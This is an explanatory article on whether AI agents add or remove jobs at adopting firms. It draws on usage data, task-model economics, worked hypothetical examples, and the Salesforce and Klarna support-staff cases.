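# Do AI agents create new jobs in the firms that adopt them?

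## How AI agents change the work a firm needs from people

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with limited human input. It plans, uses software tools and takes actions such as editing a file or placing an order. Use of agents grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, first in software development and then in document drafting, data analysis and other office work. Whether firms that adopt agents end up creating jobs is disputed.

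An AI agent can both reduce and increase a firm's need for people, so the net effect on jobs is not obvious. A firm that gives its invoice checking to an agent needs fewer hours of invoice checking, but it also needs someone to set up the agent, review its results and investigate the discrepancies it finds. If costs fall, the firm may also win more customers and need people to serve them. Some observers think agents mainly cut demand for labour because the lost hours outweigh the new work. Others expect the new work to make up for the lost hours. Still others think agents shift work towards experienced staff without adding jobs.

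Executives and employees also disagree about whether AI will reduce employment. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who predicted on average that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. Employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. Both predicted changes are small and cover all kinds of AI, not only agents. Nine in ten of the executives had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years.

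### Agents and assistants

An AI assistant helps a person who still does the task step by step, for example by suggesting the next line of code while a programmer types. An agent carries out the steps itself, for example by taking a bug report, finding the fault, rewriting the code and running the tests. Real products mix the two. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's agentic tool Codex with its chatbot ChatGPT and found that in one week of June 2026 the model used an outside tool in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. So some Codex use is plain conversation, and ChatGPT sometimes acts as an agent.

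A person can leave an agent running and start another, which matters for employment. More than 10% of Codex users managed three or more agents at the same time at least once a week.

The longest public record of the shift comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from millions of users to more than 400 AI models. It counts tokens, the short words and parts of longer words that a model reads and writes. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) class a token as agentic if it belongs to a response that ends with the model calling a software tool. They also link exposure to agents with slower growth in job advertisements.

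| Month | All tokens on OpenRouter (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

The agentic share stayed below 10% until autumn 2025, apart from a spike in May, and then rose every month. Tokens outside the agentic class also grew over the same period, about fiftyfold, from 2.2 trillion a month to 112 trillion.

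These figures describe one platform, which handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and they measure volume of text. Agent and coding tasks use much more text per request than other tasks. In a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, the average coding request used about 61,000 tokens and the average agent task about 48,000, while other requests averaged about 9,500. Agent and coding tasks together made up two thirds of the sampled tokens, but at those averages they were only about a quarter of the requests. Similarly, in Johnston and colleagues' data, 17.3% of ChatGPT and Codex users on business accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet Codex produced 63.3% of those accounts' output tokens.

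Counting firms gives a much lower number still. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses that use AI in any business function at 19.8% in early May 2026. By late September it had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. The share is much higher among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated a recent average of 40.7% for those with 250 or more employees. The Bureau's question covers chatbots as well as agents, so the share of firms with agents cannot be higher than the share using AI and is probably a good deal lower.

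### Tasks, jobs and routine work

A job is a set of tasks done by one person. Agents take over individual tasks, such as checking an invoice, so whether a job disappears depends on what other tasks it includes. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, describes a typical role as including routine execution, search, coordination and documentation, but also exceptions, relationships, judgement and accountability. According to the guide, agents will take over parts of the searching, drafting and standard execution, and it recommends that people keep the exceptions and the responsibility. If an agent takes over invoice checking, an accounts clerk may still have most of a job, or the firm may combine the remaining work of three clerks into one job.

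Economists used to largely agree on which tasks machines would take over. A conventional computer follows rules that somebody has to write down first. Economists called work that people could codify in this way "routine", and in practice it meant clerical work and repetitive manual work. Much professional work looked safe because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966, we know more than we can tell. A lawyer who drafts a good contract, for example, cannot write out the full procedure.

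AI models can pick up unwritten knowledge because they learn from examples. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes recent theory in which AI acquires this knowledge and can then draft contracts, diagnose problems and advise on strategy. For agents, routine labour should therefore be defined as work that follows well-specified steps and has a result that is easy to check, whatever the occupation. A lot of programming fits this definition, because a ticket describes the fault and tests check the fix.

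Usage data show that exposure to AI extends beyond clerical work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that language models could in theory perform 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Actual use is far lower. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that Claude covers only 33% of tasks in the computer and mathematical group. But computer programmers are the most exposed occupation in Anthropic's ranking, at 75%, ahead of data entry keyers at 67%. An analysis that looked for displacement only among clerks would therefore miss the most exposed occupation.

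### The work that agents bring with them

Supervision is the human work of setting up, directing, monitoring and reviewing agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of software developers, describes a shift from doing the work to defining its goals, evaluating the outcome and stepping in when needed.

Some of the work that firms need from people after adopting agents is new in kind. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) traces this point to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety research that developed in the early 1980s around the automation of safety-critical systems. Its central idea is that automation changes what people do rather than simply leaving them less to do. The essay responds to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which describes one heavy adopter. By August 2026, interactive agents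 at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week, so employees built tools to keep track of the agents. Anthropic sells these agents and has rebuilt its work around them, and few firms have gone nearly as far.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a procurement manager who supervises several agents, each handling a different purchase. When two of them stop to ask a question, both wait for the manager. The hours a firm spends on supervision therefore depend on how often agents need an answer as well as on how much they produce.

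Follow-on work is human work that arises because an agent produced something. For example, an engineer might repair a fault that an agent found, or an account manager might look after a customer whom an agent won. Unlike most of the reviewing involved in supervision, this work would still be necessary if the agent never made a mistake, because the fault would still need repair and the customer would still call.

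### Three effects on the demand for labour

Economists describe three effects of automation on demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when lower costs lead a firm to produce and sell more. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

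*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compares 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. Where automation removed 10% of a group's tasks, hours worked per person fell by 8.2% and wages fell by 12% relative to other groups. Where new tasks added 10%, hours rose by 26% and relative wages by 8.5%. New tasks can evidently matter as much as lost ones. However, the comparison leaves out the productivity effect, because a gain shared by all groups does not show up as a difference between them, and the period ends before AI agents existed. The comparison also does not show that new tasks go to the people who lost the old ones.

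### An accounting identity

For a single firm, a line of arithmetic keeps these effects apart:

**human hours = output × (direct hours + supervision hours + follow-on hours)**

The three kinds of hours in the brackets are hours per unit of output. Direct hours are those people still spend on the task itself. The identity is an accounting rule. It holds for any firm at any time, provided that someone counts all the hours, and it predicts nothing. It is useful because it stops people from counting only the hours that suit their case. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which argues that agents can replace people in companies' internal governance reviews, likewise measures the saving against all human work, including the work of operating the system, maintaining it and resolving its exceptions.

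Suppose a firm handles 10,000 insurance claims a month, and each takes one hour of a person's time. After the firm adopts agents, direct work falls to 0.2 hours a claim, while supervision adds 0.1 hours and follow-on work adds another 0.1.

| Term | Before agents | With agents | What people disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (claims a month) | 10,000 | 10,000 | Whether lower costs bring in more business |
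| Direct hours per claim | 1.0 | 0.2 | How much of the task agents take over |
| Supervision hours per claim | 0 | 0.1 | How much oversight agents need, and for how long |
| Follow-on hours per claim | 0 | 0.1 | Whether agents' output makes further work for people |
| Human hours a month | 10,000 | 4,000 | Who works these hours, and whether they form new jobs |

If the number of claims stays the same, the human work the firm needs drops from 10,000 hours a month to 4,000. If a full-time employee works 160 hours a month, the firm needs 25 people instead of about 63. Each claim now takes 0.4 hours of human work, so the firm would have to handle 25,000 claims a month, 2.5 times as many as before, to need 10,000 hours again.

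The displacement effect appears in the direct hours and the productivity effect in output. Supervision and follow-on hours include the part of the reinstatement effect that comes with the existing product; a wholly new product would need a separate line. All the numbers are assumptions, and changing them shows how much each disputed point affects the hours the firm needs. With no growth in claims, supervision and follow-on work would together have to take 0.8 hours a claim, four times the assumed amount, to keep total hours unchanged. If agents improve and supervision halves to 0.05 hours a claim, the firm needs 3,500 hours, and claims would have to rise to almost 2.9 times their original number to restore the old total.

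Growth on that scale is hard to picture in claims handling, where the number of claims depends on how many customers the insurer has and how often they suffer losses. It is easier to picture for a product that people would buy much more of if it were cheaper. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by one per cent.

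### New tasks, new titles, more staff, more jobs

Arguments about whether agents "create jobs" often confuse four different outcomes. Half of the claims firm's remaining 4,000 hours go to supervision and follow-on work that did not exist before, but the firm needs 6,000 fewer hours of work from people overall. Evidence that people in a firm are doing new tasks therefore doesn't rule out a large fall in the work the firm needs from them.

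New job titles do not necessarily mean new jobs. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, said that AI had created 13 job categories there that did not exist two years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn’t Exist Before AI* (2026). But a firm can give a new title to an existing employee, and it can also give employees a lot of new work without changing their titles. A count of titles therefore does not show how many people the firm employs or how many it would have employed without AI.

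A firm's headcount rises when it hires more people than leave, so a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if it stops replacing leavers. The Census Bureau has asked American businesses how AI changed their total employment over six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises the round from November 2025 to February 2026, in which 2.3% said it had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% saw no change. The near-balance between increases and decreases is limited evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because most of these businesses did not use AI and the percentages count firms, so a company that cut a thousand posts counts the same as a shop that added one.

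Job growth at a firm that adopts agents doesn't show that jobs have grown across the economy, because the firm may have taken business from its competitors. Suppose the claims firm reaches 25,000 claims a month by taking the additional 15,000 from rivals that spend an hour of human work on each. Its own staff are back to 10,000 hours, so a study of that firm alone would find that agents had not reduced human work, even though the rivals have lost 15,000 hours.

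## The case that agents mainly reduce demand for labour

Those who expect agents to cut employment accept that firms will need people to supervise the agents, and that lower costs will bring in some extra business. But they expect both gains to be smaller than the loss of hours people spend doing the work themselves, and they expect agents to take over much of the supervision too. They usually base this argument on the task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed to study robots and office software.

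### How the task model works

In the task model, a firm makes a product by completing a set of tasks, such as designing a car, buying the parts and welding them together. In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) treats a worker and a machine as perfect substitutes within any narrow task the machine can do, so the firm gives the task to whichever costs less. The labour cost of a task is the hourly wage divided by the number of times a worker can do the task in an hour. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices in that time costs $3 an invoice. If an agent can check an invoice for $0.50, the firm gives the task to the agent and saves $2.50 an invoice.

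Automation shifts tasks from people to machines, but a better tool does not. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an improved drill, which makes a worker faster at drilling but leaves the drilling to the worker. An AI assistant is closer to the drill, while an agent takes over tasks that people did.

Once the boundary has moved, the change in demand for labour is a sum of the three effects:

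**change in demand for labour = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect**

Suppose agents take over tasks that account for 10% of a firm's demand for labour (the displacement effect). If lower costs bring in enough business to add back 4% (the productivity effect), and new tasks add 3%, demand falls by 3%. The displacement effect depends on how many tasks the agents take over, while the productivity effect depends on how much money the firm saves on each of them, which can be a lot or almost nothing.

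The model is neutral in the dispute. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith uses it to argue against forecasts of job loss, pointing out that power looms replaced master weavers but also created work for technicians and engineers. The model's firmest prediction is about pay as a share of revenue. According to Restrepo's review, automation lowers that share at the firms that adopt it, and can do so even while they hire more people.

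### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough for firms to adopt but saves them little. The self-checkout till is a common example. According to Quartz (2026), it mostly shifts work from employees to customers, so shops employ fewer cashiers but groceries don't become cheaper. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises, but the shop employs three fewer people.

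A made-up translation firm shows why this is the worst case for labour. The firm translates 1,000 documents a month, and each takes ten hours of work at $30 an hour. An agent then takes over six of those hours, and the remaining four include checking its work. The agent costs $160 a document in one version of the example and $30 in the other. In both, the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5.

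| | Before agents | So-so agent | Cheap agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per document | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of the agent per document | none | $160 | $30 |
| Total cost per document | $300 | $280 | $150 |
| Documents a month | 1,000 | 1,109 | 2,828 |
| Human hours a month | 10,000 | 4,436 | 11,314 |

Both agents displace the same six hours of human work. The so-so agent lowers the price of a translation by only 7%, so sales hardly grow and the firm needs less than half the human work it needed before. The cheap agent halves the price, and sales grow enough that the firm needs more human hours than before. If the agent cost more than $180 a document, the firm would not adopt it and its translators would work as before. Demand for labour therefore falls most when the agent costs just under $180.

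The result for the cheap agent depends on customers responding strongly to price. If the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, the firm would need only about 5,700 hours a month.

### The American record before and after 1987

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this framework to the United States since the Second World War, and the NBER summarised their results in *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019). Between 1947 and 1987, displacement (machines taking over tasks) and reinstatement (new tasks appearing) were about equal in size, and the wage bill per head of population grew by 2.5% a year.

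Between 1987 and 2017 the displacement effect was considerably larger than before, and the reinstatement effect much smaller. Growth in the wage bill per head slowed from about 2.5% a year to 1.33%, and almost stopped after 2000. Productivity growth also slowed, to about 1.54% a year, so the productivity effect offset less of the displacement. Manufacturing fared worst, with displacement reducing demand for labour there by about 30% over the three decades.

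These estimates are the best historical support for the displacement view, because they show that new tasks do not automatically keep up with lost ones. They are weaker evidence about agents, because they end in 2017 and cover automation by industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools and clerical software.

Nobody has measured reinstatement for agents, so projections have to assume it. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) identifies seventeen kinds of job that agents could create, such as AI compliance officer, and assumes that new roles will replace 50% to 80% of lost ones. In its lowest scenario, agents displace about 58,000 positions and create between 29,000 and 46,000. This net loss is a result of the assumption, not a finding, because any replacement rate below 100% produces one. The assumption also matters in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), where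 labour's share of income settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones.

### Why agents might differ from earlier machines

Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, breaks the argument about AI into three premises: AI systems will be able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar occupations within about a decade, employers will prefer them to people, and too few new jobs will appear to replace the old ones.

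A good deal of evidence supports the premise about capability. Tawil cites GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI assembled with experienced professionals. The tasks take a person seven hours on average. On 220 of them, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. But professionals had already defined those tasks and specified what to deliver, which somebody in an actual job has to work out first.

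The main argument for rapid adoption is that agents could save firms money. Agents work at any hour, and top American lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, so firms have a strong incentive to automate some of their work. Rivals built around AI from the start could also force slower firms to follow. But Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale notes that many hospitals kept patients' records on paper for decades after they could have digitised them. Her comment appears in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Tawil also accepts that in the short term firms would still need teams of people to direct the agents and verify their output.

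Agents could differ from looms and robots by being able to do the new jobs that their adoption creates. A robot that welds cars cannot also work as a robot technician, but an agent that can learn a wide range of office tasks might take on new ones as soon as they appear. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They divide work into very small "atomistic" tasks and argue that innovation only recombines these. For example, prompt engineering, the job of writing good instructions for an AI model, combines tasks that people had long done: deciding what output is wanted, drafting an instruction, reading and evaluating the result, and trying again. A machine that can do each of the component tasks can therefore do the new job too.

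Supervision also breaks down into reading an agent's output, comparing it with the instructions and deciding whether to accept it. If a second agent can do these tasks, fewer human hours are left to offset displacement. Suppose that in the claims firm described earlier, agents take over all the supervision and half the follow-on work. Human time per claim then falls from 0.4 hours to 0.25, and the firm would need four times its original number of claims, rather than two and a half times, to restore its original human hours.

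Korinek and Suh show that new jobs draw on old abilities, but not that machines have all of those abilities or will soon. Their results depend on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. If it has none, and enough difficult tasks remain, people always have work that machines cannot do and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can fall even earlier, once so few tasks require people that some workers have to compete with machines on price. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for people.

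Their model assumes a fixed supply of labour, so a fall in demand in the model lowers pay rather than cutting jobs. Where pay cannot fall far enough, the same fall in demand would put people out of work.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion about pay from a similar starting point, an economy in which AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. In this model, labour's share of income tends to zero because computing power keeps growing and the human workforce does not. But total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI, because a group of workers could always withdraw and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much. The argument weakens if workers and machines compete for land or energy, and the pre-AI economy used for comparison has no computing at all. The result also concerns workers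 as a group. If computing power is plentiful, people whose last remaining task becomes automatable take a sudden pay cut. If it is scarce, firms automate that task only once the computing costs no more than the workers, so pay does not drop suddenly.

The fall in labour's share could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can together perform 10²¹ calculations a second at their peak and that one human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Using the lower estimate for the brain, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers.

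### Who forecasts large losses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast in May 2025. He said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to PYMNTS's *AI's Great Jobs Debate Requires a History Lesson*. Tawil quotes him as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully balancing the losses. The investor Vinod Khosla went further in 2025 and predicted that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030, according to the Oman Observer. Elon Musk has said that AI will make work "optional".

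Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia is the most prominent economist to support this view. In April 2026 he warned that safety nets built for temporary shocks might not be enough, because this one "might actually be a more permanent shock". Another economist, Daniel Susskind, has argued that there may not be enough demand for labour to employ everyone who wants a job. Tawil places Acemoglu in a different group, which expects AI to change work gradually, over several decades.

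Several of these people have ties to companies that sell AI. Amodei runs one, Korinek was about to take leave from his university to join Anthropic when he spoke in April, and Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. These ties don't make the forecasts wrong, but predicting that AI will replace half of junior office staff also implies that the companies' products are good enough to do that work.

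Most economists expect less dramatic effects than Amodei does. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute helped survey 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), Futurism reports. Most of the economists expected growth to be slightly faster than usual over the next five and 25 years. They expected millions of jobs to disappear only if AI improved rapidly, which they thought possible but unlikely. Executives are also far more cautious than Amodei about their own firms. About 40% of employers expect to cut staff as AI automates tasks, according to Fortune (2026), but the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected only a very small cut on average.

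### The objection from history

Critics reply that people have often predicted lasting technological unemployment and been wrong. The World Economic Forum (2024) notes that the American economy added 120 million jobs over 80 years of rapid technical change. The think tank CEPA cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that labour's share of British income rose only from 61% in 1770 to 62% in 1860, during the Industrial Revolution. CEPA also notes that about ten years ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiology would cease to be a human profession. His mistake is a particular problem for the displacement view because Korinek and Suh based the timing of their scenarios on another of his estimates, that AI could match people at every task within five to 20 years of 2023.

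Supporters of the view answer that the long-run totals hide heavy losses. Wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply after the mechanical loom spread, even though Britain as a whole grew richer. They can also point out that reinstatement was weak after 1987, so the favourable pattern of the post-war decades did not continue on its own.

People who expect agents to reduce demand for labour mainly argue that AI differs in kind from earlier machines. In Tawil's summary, Amodei argues that older technologies improved over decades, affected particular industries and left people obvious things to do, such as loading raw materials or operating the machine. He argues that AI has improved within a few years, affects junior staff in many fields at once and is quickly losing the weaknesses that would have left work for people.

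This answer depends on the premise that agents can take over new tasks. If they can, the historical record is a poor guide, because in every earlier case the new tasks went to people. If agents keep failing at some part of each new job, the old pattern could well continue. Forecasters can also be right about the direction of a technology and badly wrong about its effect on an occupation within ten years, as the case of the radiologists shows.

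### Salesforce and Klarna

Companies have made their boldest claims about replacing staff in customer support. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, uses its own agent product, Agentforce, to answer its customers' questions. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that this had cut the support workforce by almost half (ITPro, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff*). He also said that about 9,000 people had handled customers' questions a year earlier, and that agents now handled half of those questions (VCPost, *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls*, 2025).

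Salesforce's own descriptions are less dramatic. In a statement quoted by VCPost, it said it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left and had moved "hundreds" of employees into sales, professional services and similar work. Salesforce later said that the support team had shrunk through attrition and redeployment, and that Agentforce resolves 63% of customers' questions. If only hundreds of people moved, most of a reduction of 4,000 must have come from people leaving the company, but Salesforce does not say how many left by choice.

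Salesforce was hiring elsewhere at the same time. The same account mentions thousands of additional roles in sales and professional services, and a team that evaluates the agents' answers and needed to double in size. That team's manager recruited from the existing support staff, so the new supervision work went to current employees. *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (Tech Times, June 2026) reported that the company would not add engineers in the following year. Benioff credited AI with a 30% rise in productivity, after a software migration that should have taken 231 days took 13. By September the company planned to increase hiring in Britain, according to Kelly's *‘We remain true to our mission’* (2026).

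The cut in support staff looks real, although the figures come from Salesforce and its chief executive. It does not amount to a cut across the whole company. Salesforce is also an unusual adopter because it sells agents. Some of its new employees build AI systems for customers, and a firm that only buys agents has no such source of growth. Growth at an adopter is also unsurprising, since Restrepo, in his review of automation, expects adopting firms to expand relative to their competitors, as the claims firm did in the earlier example.

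Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Fortune (2024) notes that Klarna outsources its customer service, so the figure describes work that contractors would otherwise have done, not 700 people whom Klarna dismissed. Klarna's own workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year, but Finextra reports that this happened through natural attrition.

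In 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again, which Finextra described as an admission that customers often still want to talk to a human. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, denied that the project had failed and said the company was giving AI more customer service work, not less, according to OODA Loop's summary of his response, *Klarna CEO*. Klarna's later figures are consistent with his claim. In November 2025 he said the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

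Klarna reversed its decision not to hire new human agents, but it didn't abandon automation. Customer Experience Dive reports that by 2026 the company was using AI to answer easy questions and presenting human help as a "VIP experience". It recruits some of its human agents from among its customers, who can take on shifts much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, still plans to reduce both headcount and outsourcing in the long term.

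In February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without any layoffs, as about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna hired nobody, its workforce would drop below 2,000 within two years at that rate, so his forecast leaves room for it to keep hiring, but more slowly than people leave. He has also said that savings from automation go into higher pay for those who remain, so that total wage costs stay flat, according to HRreview. If wage costs stayed flat while the workforce shrank by a third to 2,000, average pay would rise by half.

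## The case that agents create new work for people

People who expect agents to create work accept that agents will take over many existing tasks. But they argue that the range of paid work has kept growing, and that when a machine takes over part of a job, the person doing the rest can often do it better. Even Dario Amodei, who in 2025 forecast heavy job losses, made the second point in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans takes him to mean that the remaining tenth could expand to fill the day, but adds that there might instead be less work and fewer people doing it.

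### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The best evidence that new work keeps appearing comes from the American census. Respondents describe their jobs in their own words, and Census Bureau staff sort the answers using an index of about 30,000 detailed job titles. When enough people report a job that the index lacks, the Bureau adds it. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions to find when each title first appeared.

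Orville and Wilbur Wright described themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in 1910. The census index of occupations added "airplane designer" in 1950, "fingernail technician" in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018.

Autor and colleagues estimate that most American workers are now in job specialities that first appeared after 1940. VoxEU's *The Geography and Determinants of ‘New Work’ in the United States* (2024) gives the share as 63% of employment in 2018.

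Most new titles are specialities within older occupations. A solar electrician is still an electrician, and a fingernail technician is a beautician who concentrates on nails. Many people with new titles would have had work under an older one, so the 63% does not measure how many jobs new kinds of work added. It does show that a list of the tasks people do today is a poor guide to what they will do in several decades.

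The estimate is also rough. Public census files leave out people's own descriptions of their jobs, so researchers have usually worked from the index. If an occupation has 200 titles and ten are new, they assume that 5% of its workers do new work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes a new title attracts its full share of workers immediately. The number of workers with a new title probably builds up over time, and some titles fall out of use.

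For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues read job descriptions from the 1940 and 1950 censuses and from surveys between 2011 and 2023. People in new work were younger, better educated and better paid than others in the same occupation and industry, and the newest job titles carried the largest pay premium. Their preferred explanation is that few people know how to do a new job, so employers pay extra until the knowledge spreads. If that is right, new work benefits workers more than the same number of extra hours in an old occupation.

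### Which inventions led to new work

Autor and colleagues also asked where the new titles came from. They compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of every occupation, one of what it produces and one of the tasks its workers perform. They call a patent an augmentation innovation if it resembles what an occupation produces, and an automation innovation if it resembles the tasks. For example, a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails is an augmentation innovation for beauticians, while a 1976 machine for processing mail is an automation innovation for mail handlers. Some patents fall into both groups and some into neither.

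New job titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not predict new titles, even though the two kinds of patent tend to cluster in the same occupations. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. Growth in an occupation might attract inventors, rather than result from their inventions. To address this, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict the later flow of patents, and found the same pattern.

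Demand affected the appearance of new job titles separately from technology. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new titles in the occupations it hit, while changes in the population's age structure sped up their arrival in others. This helps explain why new kinds of job kept appearing in low-paid personal services, where there was little relevant invention.

The distinction suggests that agents' effect on jobs depends a lot on how firms use them, even if the agents run on the same AI model. An agent that checks invoices looks like automation. An agent that lets a small law firm sell contract reviews to shopkeepers who could never afford one before is closer to augmentation, because it changes what the firm offers.

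This pattern may not repeat. Since 1980 the job-reducing effect of automation patents seems to have grown stronger, while the job-creating effect of augmentation patents has not, although Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too coarse to settle this. The location of new work has also changed. Before 1980 much of it appeared in middle-paid factory and office occupations, but since then it has appeared mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. An accounts clerk displaced by an agent may not be qualified for the professional jobs or want the service jobs.

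Growth in new work across the economy also does not protect any particular group of workers. When AT&T introduced mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940, the number of local telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade in the cities that adopted it.

The census index is too slow to show whether agents have started to create new occupations, because it adds a title only after many people hold the job. Autor and colleagues also leave open whether AI will shift the balance towards automation.

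### When the quality of one task affects all the others

The second part of the case concerns the tasks that remain in a job after some are automated. The simplest versions of the task model assume that automating one task has no effect on how well a worker does the next. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. Its title refers to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In that theory, one bad step can ruin the whole product, as when a tax return with perfect arithmetic uses another client's income.

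In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

**output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n**

A worker has a fixed amount of time and does a task better the more time they spend on it. If a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. If the worker splits the day equally, output is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/256. Machines then take over two of the tasks and do them as well as the worker did. The worker can now spend half the day on each of the other two, so output rises to 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/64, four times as much. All of the gain comes from the extra time the worker has for the remaining tasks. Output would rise even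 if the machines did their tasks worse than the worker had, as long as their quality was above 1/8.

The table extends the example to any number of automated tasks and to a better machine. It shows output as a multiple of the original 1/256.

| Tasks done by machines | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output with machine quality 1/4 | Output with machine quality 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 of the day | 1 | 1 |
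| 1 | 1/3 of the day | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1/2 of the day | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | the whole day | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | no worker | 1 | 16 |

Automating the last task reduces output in both cases, because the machine replaces a person who by then spends the whole day on that one task and does it very well. Gans and Goldfarb describe this as a rising "barrier" to automating the last tasks (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 440*).

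The better machine also shows why firms may adopt automation in jumps. The first machine adds 3.7 times the original output, the second 11.3 times and the third 16 times. If each machine cost five times the value of the original output, a firm would lose money by automating one task and make money by automating three. A firm can therefore automate nothing for a long time and then automate several tasks at once, without any sudden improvement in the technology.

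Gans and Goldfarb's best-known example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over counting notes, yet the number of tellers did not collapse, and tellers spent more time on customer relationships. A purchasing manager who no longer has to schedule meetings and retrieve data could likewise spend most of the day negotiating. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it. Many other things affected the number of tellers, including how many branches the banks opened.

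### Why more valuable workers may still mean fewer of them

In the four-task example, the worker's time becomes more valuable because each hour now contributes to a larger output. Pay can therefore rise even though machines do half the job. But the model does not determine how many workers the firm hires.

If a firm has 100 of these workers and each starts producing four times as much, 25 could match its old output. To keep all 100, the firm would have to sell four times as much, or improve its product enough that customers would pay four times as much for it. As with the translation firm, the outcome depends on how strongly customers respond.

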